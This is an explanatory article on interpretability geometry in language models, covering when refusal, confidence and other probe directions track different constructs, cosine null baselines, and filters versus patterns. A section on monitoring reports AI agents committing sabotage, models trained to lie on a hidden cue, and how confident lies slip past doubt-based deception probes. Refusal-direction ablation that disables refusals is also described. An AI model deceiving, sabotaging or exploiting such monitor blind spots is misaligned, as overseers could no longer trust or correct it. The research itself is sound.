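# What shows that two interpretability directions track different constructs

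## What is claimed when two directions are said to track different constructs?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, much of this work involves looking for directions, which are lines through the space of the model's internal numbers along which some property, such as refusal or confidence, seems to rise and fall. Researchers who find two directions in one model often report that they are separate, usually because the angle between them is close to 90 degrees. But "separate" can mean at least four things here, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

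### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, the activation. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model at the centre of Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back:

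x_next = x + (what the layer computes from x)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, the activation is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. The underlying hypothesis is that at least some concepts each correspond to a direction, so that moving along it means more or less of the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

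Take a chat model, and suppose that someone has found a refusal direction r and a confidence direction c in it. The refusal score of an activation x is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products):

refusal score = r · x

The confidence score is likewise c · x. A linear readout of this kind is called a probe. The dot product of the two directions, r · c, is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.

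As for where r and c come from, the simplest recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on examples with the property and on examples without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests, rescaled to length 1

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) computed a confidence direction for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. From the questions it got right, they chose 25 where its probability for the best answer was far above its probability for abstaining, and 25 where the gap was small. The confidence direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets.

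Two interventions use a direction to change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

After that, the refusal score is exactly zero on every input. The interventions matter because a probe can only show that information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that this information may be left over from earlier processing and unused later in the network. The confidence direction in Gemma easily passes the intervention test. When Kumaran and colleagues steered with it, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

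### The refusal direction of 2024

Much of this work goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each layer and each token position just after the instruction. They kept the single candidate direction that worked best when they intervened on it. Ablating that direction at all layers and tokens largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. After the ablation, scores on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic mostly stayed close to their original values.

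Later work has qualified the "single direction" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. For instance, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions that share a large component. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, rather than refused with answered ones, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

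Pushing up along r makes a model decline to answer, and so does pushing down along c. The two directions may reflect separate mechanisms or a single tendency to decline.

Some papers rely on the cosine between the two directions, which is the quickest measure to compute. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model between the refusal direction and a direction for the model's assistant character, and describes the two as "operating in largely independent subspaces". But random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular, and the paper's random controls reach 0.04. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an angle of 75 degrees in Gemma-2-9B between a direction for refusing harmful requests and one for refusals that concern the model itself, but acknowledges that such an angle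 does not establish independence under intervention. It relies on ablation and steering to establish that.

### Four claims in one word

A construct, in the sense that psychologists gave the word, is the property that a measurement is meant to capture. Refusal and confidence are constructs; r and c are attempts to measure them. So "refusal and confidence are separate" could mean any of these:

1. The vectors r and c differ.
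2. The scores r · x and c · x differ across inputs.
3. Intervening on r and intervening on c have different effects.
4. Refusal and confidence are different properties.

Different vectors are cheap, since two estimates from different data will almost never coincide exactly. They need not give different scores. Suppose that there is a direction u, at a right angle to r, along which every activation has the same value k. And suppose that the confidence direction someone has extracted happens to be c = −(r + 3u)/√10. Its cosine with r is −0.32, an angle of 108 degrees, so it looks like a different vector. But its score is

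c · x = −(r · x + 3k)/√10

which is the refusal score turned upside down, shrunk and shifted by a constant. Every input that scores higher on refusal scores lower on confidence, without exception, and anyone who has the first score learns nothing from the second.

Two directions can give different scores even when their causal effects are the same. The effects are trivially the same if nothing later in the network depends on either direction, because intervening on r or c then changes nothing. The scores can also agree on particular prompts. For example, the model may score high on both refusal and confidence when asked for a well-known bomb recipe, and low on both when asked for an obscure footballer's birthday.

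Two directions can have the same effect under steering but different effects under ablation. Suppose r and c are orthogonal unit vectors, everything downstream depends only on the difference r · x − c · x, and the model declines whenever that difference is above 1. Suppose also that the bomb request scores 5 on r and 3 on c, while the footballer request scores 0 and −2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the model declines both requests. Adding 2r raises the difference by 2 on every input, and so does subtracting 2c, so steering does not distinguish the two directions. Ablation does. With r ablated, the model answers the bomb request and declines the footballer request, and with c ablated, it declines the bomb request and answers the footballer request. A claim about a direction's "causal effect" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

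Kazei obtained three candidate refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many candidate features) and one by direct optimisation. They are between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Steering the model along any of them turned most of its confidently wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those openings led to actual refusals, and forcing the opening words without changing the activations also led to refusals about a third of the time. The three directions may share little more than control over how the reply begins.

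Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason to expect such cases. A small push v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ can change the direction a lot without changing the effect. This argument is first-order, so it need not hold for large pushes.

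Two directions can have different effects and still track a single construct. Suppose steering along one direction makes the model answer with a flat "No", while steering along another produces three sentences of apology and a list of alternatives. The outputs differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and a simple classifier could sort them, but someone who wants to know whether the model complies would call both of them refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar case, in which steering along distinct directions gave similar refusal rates and the main difference was in how the models phrased the refusal.

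It is harder to decide whether "I won't tell you" and "I don't know" reflect different constructs than whether curtness and politeness do. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the directions for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests share a component but are not the same. One could count these as three constructs or as one construct that appears in three situations. The choice depends partly on what the word "construct" is used for, so another experiment may not settle it.

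Finally, two constructs can differ even when their data and directions are the same. Suppose a model refused every harmful request in a dataset and answered every harmless one. A difference in means for harmfulness would compare the same two groups of examples as one for refusal, so the two vectors would be identical, with a cosine of 1. Yet harmfulness is a property of the user's request, and refusal is a property of the model's reply. No analysis of this dataset could distinguish the two, because it contains no harmful requests that the model answered and no harmless ones that it refused. The 2024 direction comes from similar data, which is why it remained unclear which construct it tracked.

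### What a monitor might be measuring

Which construct a probe tracks matters in practice because probes are becoming serious candidates for monitoring AI systems as they work. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehood on AI agents that commit sabotage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on another language model, Kimi K3, did.

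Suppose a company trains a probe to detect dishonesty, but the probe detects uncertainty instead. The test set has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and the model was unsure in 90 of the lies and 10 of the honest answers. The probe catches 90% of the lies with 10% false alarms, so it looks like a decent lie detector, but it misses all 10 confident lies. If the model later lies mostly about things it is sure of, the probe will be close to useless, and the company would have had no warning of this from the original test.

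Even a perfect test result would not settle what a direction tracks. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example that also applies here. Let T be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let N be 1 when the model is unsure and 0 when it is not. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every lie above every honest answer, so both are perfect by the usual measure. But only the second score changes when the model's uncertainty changes and its honesty does not.

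Some evidence suggests that the confident case is real, although it comes from asking models how likely their answers were to be true, not from probes. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that low reported belief was a good sign of deception in Qwen3-32B. On two benchmarks, the model's reported belief was lower for a deceptive answer than for a non-deceptive one 86 to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

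Asad and colleagues then tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name in the user's message. In two of these models, the average reported belief in the false answers was 0.84 and 0.87, and in one of the two, a Qwen model, detection fell to about chance. Asad and colleagues think that these models behave as though they believed the falsehood, so it is debatable whether the answers are lies, but a monitor that looks for doubt misses them in either case.

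Confusing two constructs can also produce false alarms. The baseline deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a model that, while playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a customer's worry about the 737 MAX.

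## How close to a right angle are two unrelated directions?

Suppose a company worries that its dishonesty probe is detecting uncertainty. It could extract an uncertainty direction and compute the cosine between that direction and the probe's. If the cosine is 0.03, the angle is about 88 degrees. To interpret this, the company needs to know how large a cosine two unrelated directions typically have.

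### Two random directions

Suppose u and v are unit vectors in d dimensions, each pointing in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The cosine u · v is then v₁, the first coordinate of v.

Since v is as likely as −v, positive and negative values balance and the mean of v₁ is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, because v has length 1, and no coordinate differs from the others, so each square is 1/d on average. Therefore:

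mean of u · v = 0

variance of u · v = 1/d

standard deviation of u · v = 1/√d

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives essentially this argument for vectors with independent normal entries.

The full distribution takes a little geometry. The unit vectors whose first coordinate is z form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − z²), so there is less and less room for them as z moves away from 0. This leads to the density that Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use as a baseline:

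f(z) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)) × (1 − z²)^((d − 3)/2)

The gamma functions at the front only make the total probability 1. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, which makes intuitions from ordinary space misleading here. When d is in the thousands, the large exponent concentrates nearly all the probability at cosines near 0, and the distribution is very close to normal.

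A common width for models with about 8 billion parameters is d = 4096. The standard deviation of the cosine is then 1/64, or 0.0156, so 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within about 0.047 of zero, an angle between 87.3 and 92.7 degrees. The company's cosine of 0.03 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

### Room for more directions than dimensions

At most 4,096 vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in 4,096 dimensions. But if small deviations are allowed, there is room for far more. The chance that a random pair has a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), and N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so

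expected number of pairs beyond ±ε < N² e^(−dε²/2)

The expected number of bad pairs is below 1 as long as N is no more than e^(dε²/4). At least one set of N vectors then has no bad pairs. For ε = 0.1, that gives about 28,000 vectors, all between 84 and 96 degrees apart. For ε = 0.2, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

A model could have directions for many more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and almost every pair of directions would be nearly perpendicular. The refusal direction, for example, would be nearly perpendicular to the directions for French grammar and the colour of buses. A small cosine between the refusal and confidence directions therefore shows only that they are nearly perpendicular, as most pairs are.

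### Activations do not use the space evenly

The 1/d formula assumes isotropic vectors, meaning that every direction is equally likely. But researchers extract directions from a model's activations, which vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others.

Suppose two vectors a and b come independently from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S. The average of (a · b)² is tr(S²), where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the average squared length of each vector is tr(S). Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, combine the two into an approximation, which works if no single direction has too much of the variance:

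variance of the cosine ≈ tr(S²) / (tr S)²

If the variance is equal along k directions and zero along the rest, tr(S²)/(tr S)² equals 1/k. Its inverse, (tr S)²/tr(S²), therefore serves as an effective dimension, or participation ratio. With an effective dimension of 50, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.14, nine times the isotropic value for d = 4096. Roughly one random pair in six would then have a cosine beyond ±0.2.

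Smith and colleagues also show that, for vectors with mean zero, the variance is smallest when all directions are equally active. The isotropic formula therefore gives the narrowest possible range for chance overlaps, which makes them look more remarkable than they are.

A single direction with unusually high variance can greatly reduce the effective dimension. With equal variance along 4,096 perpendicular directions, the effective dimension is 4,096. If the variance along one of them is 1,000 and the variance along each of the others is 1, the effective dimension drops to about 26, even though the high-variance direction has only a fifth of the total variance.

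Some real models are more extreme than this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained small models with 768 numbers in each activation and found an effective dimension of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and separated out a small region of the residual stream close to the model's next-token prediction. This region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer. The rest of the residual stream was thousands of dimensions wide, but when Guda used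 the participation ratio to decide how many of its main directions to keep, it gave between 28 and 64.

Other measures give much larger numbers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports an effective rank of around 90% of the full width for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank usually gives more weight to the many weak directions, whereas a few strong ones dominate the participation ratio. The participation ratio is the relevant measure for cosines because it appears in the variance formula.

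The null distribution may not be centred on zero either. If all the vectors share a mean μ, the expected cosine is approximately |μ|²/(|μ|² + tr S), according to Smith and colleagues. Two directions that share a large component for an incidental reason, such as both coming from prompts with an extra sentence at the front, will then have a clearly positive cosine even if they are otherwise unrelated.

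### Choosing a null baseline

A researcher with access to the model does not need to rely on these formulas and can simulate a null instead. There are at least three to choose from:

| Null | How to generate it | What a cosine outside its range suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw pairs of random unit vectors in d dimensions | The two directions are more aligned, or more opposed, than arbitrary directions in the space |
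| Covariance-matched | Draw pairs of random vectors with the covariance of the model's activations | They are more aligned or opposed than arbitrary directions along which this model's activations vary |
| Label-permuted | Shuffle the labels, extract both directions again by the same recipe, and repeat many times | They are more aligned or opposed than this recipe makes them when the labels mean nothing |

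For directions extracted from labelled data, the label-permuted null is usually the best of these nulls because it accounts for the extraction method as well as the activations. When the labels are meaningless, a difference in means is just sampling noise, with covariance proportional to S. A common alternative, the discriminant direction, is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Its noise has covariance proportional to S⁻¹, so the noise is largest where the activations vary least.

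In the example with one direction of variance 1,000, the null standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.2 for differences in means. For discriminant directions it is about 0.016, assuming enough data to estimate S well. For the same activations, a cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable between differences in means but over six standard deviations from zero between discriminant directions.

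Huang and colleagues used both an isotropic and a permuted null to study search systems that rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. For pairs of passages with the same content, one machine-written and one human-written, they took the difference between the two passages' vectors. Their permutation flipped the sign of each difference at random, which preserves the pairing and the lengths of the differences and removes only the information about which passage a machine wrote. In one retriever, the mean differences from separate datasets had an average cosine of 0.51. Over 1,000 rounds of random flips, that average had a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The isotropic range for a single pair of directions in the retriever's 768 dimensions was ±0.108, so the observed 0.51 was far outside what either null predicts.

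A permutation test with 1,000 rounds cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, and modeling the tail of the null distribution accurately takes a large dataset, according to *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025).

These nulls all test for overlap. A cosine outside the null range is evidence that two directions have something in common, but a cosine inside it doesn't show that they track different constructs, because noise would also produce one. Showing that they differ would require at least the split-half agreement, which is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data.

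Two sets of directions can also be about as far apart as random ones while their scores remain related. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would give. Each probe has a direction for every answer option, so they compared the subspaces spanned by each probe's directions. Random subspaces of the same size were 88.7 degrees apart on average, and the two probes' subspaces came close to that in the late layers. But the probes' scores still arranged the questions in similar ways. On a 0 to 1 measure of this similarity, the probes reached 0.4 to 0.8, while random subspaces reached at most about 0.2. Park and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream varying more in some directions than in others.

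### Six "functional metacognitive" states

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the cosine to support a much stronger claim. They propose that language models track six states: evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that frame the same question differently. For example, one prompt tells the model that its answer "will be scored for correctness", and the other presents the question as a casual one from a friend.

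Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of six states at every layer of five models and compared the directions of the most accurate probes. The mean absolute cosine was below 0.06 in every model, and the maximum was 0.25. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent. They also count the near-right angles as evidence against the probes having learned task-specific shortcuts.

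The small cosines do not support either conclusion, because six unrelated shortcuts, such as one for the word "scored" and another for the phrase "PhD researcher", would probably be almost perpendicular as well. Six probes that had learned nothing would probably be too, and some of the paper's probes are close to that. In Qwen3-0.6B, the intentionality probe was right 50% of the time and the audience probe 55%, where guessing would give 50%. All the cosines in that model are below 0.08. Its activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the isotropic standard deviation is 0.031 and every cosine is within three standard deviations of zero.

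In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe was right only 43% of the time, and its cosine with each of the other five probes rounds to 0.00. By the paper's criterion, this failed probe would be the most independent of all. (Every probe accuracy listed for this model is a multiple of one seventh, so the test set may have been as small as seven prompts.)

The cosine of 0.25 is between evaluation awareness and intentionality in Qwen3-14B. According to a summary in the main text, all the cosines in the five models are below 0.16, but the appendix contradicts this. Qwen3-14B has d = 5120, so the isotropic standard deviation is 0.014 and 0.25 is about 18 standard deviations from zero. Being the largest of the model's 15 cosines explains little of its size, because the largest of 15 random cosines would stay below 0.042 about 96% of the time. Eight of the 15 are above 0.042.

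If the isotropic null is right, some of these directions overlap. This would not be very surprising, because the prompts for intentionality ask for "a precise, factual answer only", and a model that expects a grade may well answer that way too.

The isotropic null may be too narrow. With an effective dimension of 50, a cosine of 0.25 would be less than two standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues report no permuted baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the narrow or the wide null is more accurate, but neither supports their claim. Several pairs overlap under the narrow null, while under the wide one, unrelated directions might produce any of the cosines in the paper, from the smallest to the largest.

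The overlap is modest, even if it is real. At a single layer, a cosine of 0.25 means that a push along one direction changes the score on the other by a quarter of the push's size.

Li and colleagues took each state's probe from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the cosines compare vectors from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, evaluation awareness and perceived risk peak at layer 6, computational effort at layer 4 and audience expertise at layer 18. The paper does not give the exact layer for intentionality, so the pair with the cosine of 0.25 may also come from different layers. Comparing across layers can still be meaningful, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. But in the models that Oskin trained, the concepts' directions turned together from one layer to the next, so a small cosine between vectors from layers 4 and 18 might partly reflect this turning.

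The raw differences in means look different from the probes. For each model, Li and colleagues ran the six mean differences through principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variance. A single component explained from 68% of the variance (in Llama-4-Scout) to 97% (in Qwen3-14B). They interpret this component as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argue that the trained probes pick out what is specific to each state.

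That is possible, and it fits with how discriminant directions play down high-variance components. But the percentages could also arise if one difference were much longer than the others. If six differences are perpendicular and one is ten times as long as each of the others, a single component explains about 95% of the variance. The cosines between the raw differences would help settle this, but the paper gives cosines only for the probes.

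The steering experiments add some evidence that a few of the directions affect behaviour, but little that they do so independently. Pushing Qwen3-14B towards high rather than low self-assessed capability raised its score from 4 to 7 out of 16 maths questions, while in Qwen3-30B the same change lowered it from 14 to 13. Li and colleagues scored each push only on the behaviour it was meant to change, so they would have missed side effects on the other five states. They also report no control pushes along random directions. When they added all six directions at once, 16 of the 30 scores across the five models moved as predicted, about as many as expected by chance.

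### The same geometry from random words

Missing baselines can also undermine more elaborate geometric claims. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token, rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. It reported that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from that concept to a narrower one, such as "mammal". It also reported that categories at the same level form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

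Critics then ran the published code on categories of random words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". They found the same right angles and simplices.

The simplices appear because vectors that are nearly perpendicular and equally long are also nearly the same distance from each other. The tips of any four random vectors of equal length therefore form an almost regular tetrahedron.

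The right angles have a less obvious cause, which is that the words for the narrow concept are also among the words for the broad one. Suppose a list of 100 "animal" words includes 20 "mammal" words, and suppose all the word vectors are perpendicular with length s. Let p be the average of the 100 and c the average of the 20. Then

c · p = 20s² / (20 × 100) = s²/100

p · p = 100s² / 100² = s²/100

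(c − p) · p = 0

The step from p to c is exactly perpendicular to p, and the calculation does not depend on what the words mean. The paper's estimates are more complicated than plain averages, but the overlap can affect them in the same way.

The revised version of the paper that proposed the geometry acknowledges that the original experiments lacked baselines, and adds several. One baseline assigned the vectors to the wrong words but kept the narrow lists inside the broad ones, and it also produced right angles. A further test estimated the broad and narrow concepts from separate words. The right angles remained with the real vectors but disappeared with the shuffled ones. This is expected for shuffled vectors, because the dot product of the narrow vector c and the broad vector p is then about 0, which makes (c − p) · p about −p · p.

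## Can two nearly orthogonal directions track the same construct?

Yes. Suppose two teams extract a refusal direction from the same layer of the same model, using the same labelled prompts. One team computes the difference in means and the other computes the discriminant direction. The two directions may be almost perpendicular and still both separate refusals from answers.

### The same labels, 79 degrees apart

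Write m for the difference in means and S for the within-class covariance, which describes how activations spread around the mean of their own class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same S, then

log p(x | refused) − log p(x | answered) = (S⁻¹m) · x + constant

The quadratic terms are the same for both classes, so they cancel. A higher value of (S⁻¹m) · x therefore always means stronger evidence of refusal, and no other score separates the classes better. This gives the discriminant direction:

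w = S⁻¹m

Take two dimensions, with a variance of 100 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, no correlation between them, and m = (5, 0.5). Then

w = (5/100, 0.5/1) = (0.05, 0.5)

cosine of m and w = 0.5 / (5.02 × 0.502) = 0.20

The difference in means and the discriminant are 79 degrees apart. The difference in means lies almost along the first axis, where the class means are furthest apart. The discriminant lies almost along the second axis, where the gap between the class means and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large.

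With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the means, m classifies 60% of the examples correctly and w classifies 64%. If the means were six times as far apart, the accuracies would be 94% and 98%, but the angle between m and w would still be 79 degrees. Within each class, scores along m and w correlate at 0.71, much higher than the cosine between the directions.

Two directions can track the same construct even when they are exactly perpendicular. The gap between the means is half a standard deviation along each axis, so a probe along (1, 0) and a probe along (0, 1) both track refusal, each with about 60% accuracy.

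The discriminant can never be exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, because m · S⁻¹m is always positive, but it can come close. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest, the smallest possible cosine is

2√κ / (1 + κ)

For κ = 100, the lowest possible cosine is 0.20, so the example above is as extreme as that ratio allows. If one direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, κ is 4,095 and the cosine can be as low as 0.03. That is only two standard deviations from zero for the cosine between isotropic random directions.

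### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the data, and a filter, which recovers the signal from the data. If s is the signal, a the pattern and w the filter, then

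x = s a + noise

estimate of s = w · x

In their simplest example, one electrode records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only the first electrode. A surgeon who used the filter to locate the signal's source might operate in the wrong place.

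Correlated noise can make the mismatch larger. In another of their examples, two classes differ in their means on channel 1 but not on channel 2. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on channel 2, which has no information about the class, as on channel 1. This helps because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the filter can use channel 2 to cancel some of the noise in channel 1. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the filter. The filter and the pattern are 63 degrees apart.

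Haufe and colleagues also have a formula for turning a filter into its pattern, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to work out which parts of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder:

a = Cov(x) w / variance of (w · x)

Apply this to the discriminant. If a fraction p of the examples are refusals, the overall covariance of the activations is S + p(1 − p)mmᵀ, so

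Cov(x) w = (1 + p(1 − p) m · w) m

The result is a multiple of m. The difference in means is therefore the pattern for the discriminant filter, and the two teams have measured the same signal. Neither vector necessarily measures only refusal, though. If the refused prompts are also longer than the others, for example, part of m may represent length.

### Which instruction wins?

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found angles like these in real models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "reply in JSON" (a data format) and "reply in plain prose". They put one instruction from each pair in the system prompt, where developers give a model instructions for the whole conversation, and the other in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

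They then tried to predict which side would win from the activation at the last token before the reply. They used three methods on equal numbers of each outcome: the difference in means, the discriminant and logistic regression, which fits a filter directly to the labels. On Llama, the difference in means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.81, the discriminant 0.97 and logistic regression 0.92. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5. The mean absolute cosines between the directions, averaged over layers, were:

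| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means and discriminant | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Difference in means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Discriminant and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

Isotropic random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.012. So two standard methods, using the same labels, gave directions with a cosine less than twice the chance level. Some of the difference between the two directions may be estimation error, since a covariance matrix of this size has over 8 million distinct entries.

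It is less clear whether the difference in means tracks the outcome of the conflict. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a classifier on the metadata alone (the type of conflict, the wording styles and which of the two instructions was in the system prompt). This classifier reached 0.80 on Llama, and the difference in means barely beat it. On Qwen and gpt-oss, the difference in means scored 0.74 and 0.77, while the metadata classifier scored 0.75 and 0.77. The difference in means may therefore mostly reflect which conflict the model is facing.

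The other two directions are better evidence. Both clearly beat the metadata baseline in all three models, yet they are 68 to 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.30 to 0.37). If both were tested on the same balanced examples in Llama, their accuracies of 0.97 and 0.92 mean that they agreed on at least 89% of them. Those accuracies are each method's best, at layers 26 and 20, so the angle at those layers may be different. A hyperplane has only one normal, up to sign and length, so the three directions can't all be normals to "the same separating hyperplane", as the paper calls them. The two boundaries are different, even though they put most of the examples on the same sides.

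"Which side wins" may not be a single construct either. In Qwen, discriminants trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.50 balanced accuracy on the other categories, which is chance.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama at layer 12 on four of the conflicts. Without steering, 13.2% of the coherent replies followed the system prompt. Adding the average of four logistic regression probes, one fitted to each conflict, raised this to 53.0%. The discriminant separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it reached only 15.6% and led to refusals and repetition.

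The distinction between filters and patterns explains only part of this. Steering moves the activations, so a pattern should work better than a filter, and the discriminant is a filter that tends to lie along low-variance directions. But the four probes in the successful average are also filters, and the paper reports no steering along the difference in means, which is a pattern.

Directions with a large cosine could still differ in their effects. A single logistic regression probe fitted to all the conflicts together was close in angle to the average of the four separate probes, but steered the model much less.

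### How strange the geometry can get

How far can the filter for a feature be from its pattern, if a model stores many features at once? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied this mathematically. In their framework, each feature i has a value zᵢ, a representation vector aᵢ, which the model adds to the activation in proportion to zᵢ, and a probe vector bᵢ, which reads the value back:

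x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

The reading is exact if bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j. The representation vectors don't need to be perpendicular to one another, and neither do the probe vectors.

One of their illustrations has a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. With made-up numbers, the vectors could be:

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
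|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each probe measures its own feature perfectly and outputs 0 for the other feature. Yet the two representation vectors are 45 degrees apart, and the two probe vectors are 135 degrees apart. A researcher would conclude that the features are positively related if they compared the representations, but opposed if they compared the probes.

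Their Proposition 9 shows that this can go much further. Suppose there are N features, at most k of them are active at a time, and their values lie between −1 and 1. Choose any allowed error ε and any small number δ. If the number of dimensions is large enough (it has to grow in proportion to k² log N), there are vectors that allow a linear probe to read every feature to within ε, and for which, apart from terms that become negligible:

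- the cosine between a feature's own representation and probe vectors is below δ
- the cosine between the representation vectors of any two features is above 1 − δ
- the cosine between the probe vectors of any two features is above 1 − δ

The construction is short. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, c_N, a* and b*, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*

bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

λ = √(1/δ − 1)

For δ = 0.01, λ is about 9.95 and every aᵢ and bᵢ has a length of about 10. If the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular, then bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0, so the readings are perfect. But the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/100, and the cosine between aᵢ and aⱼ is 99/100. "Cat" and "happy" would be about 8 degrees apart because they share the large component λa*, which has no effect on any probe.

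Garg and colleagues use this result to address researchers' confusion about which weights in a sparse autoencoder contain a feature's "true" direction. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for writing them back into the activation. A feature can have both a probe direction and a representation direction, and the two need not match.

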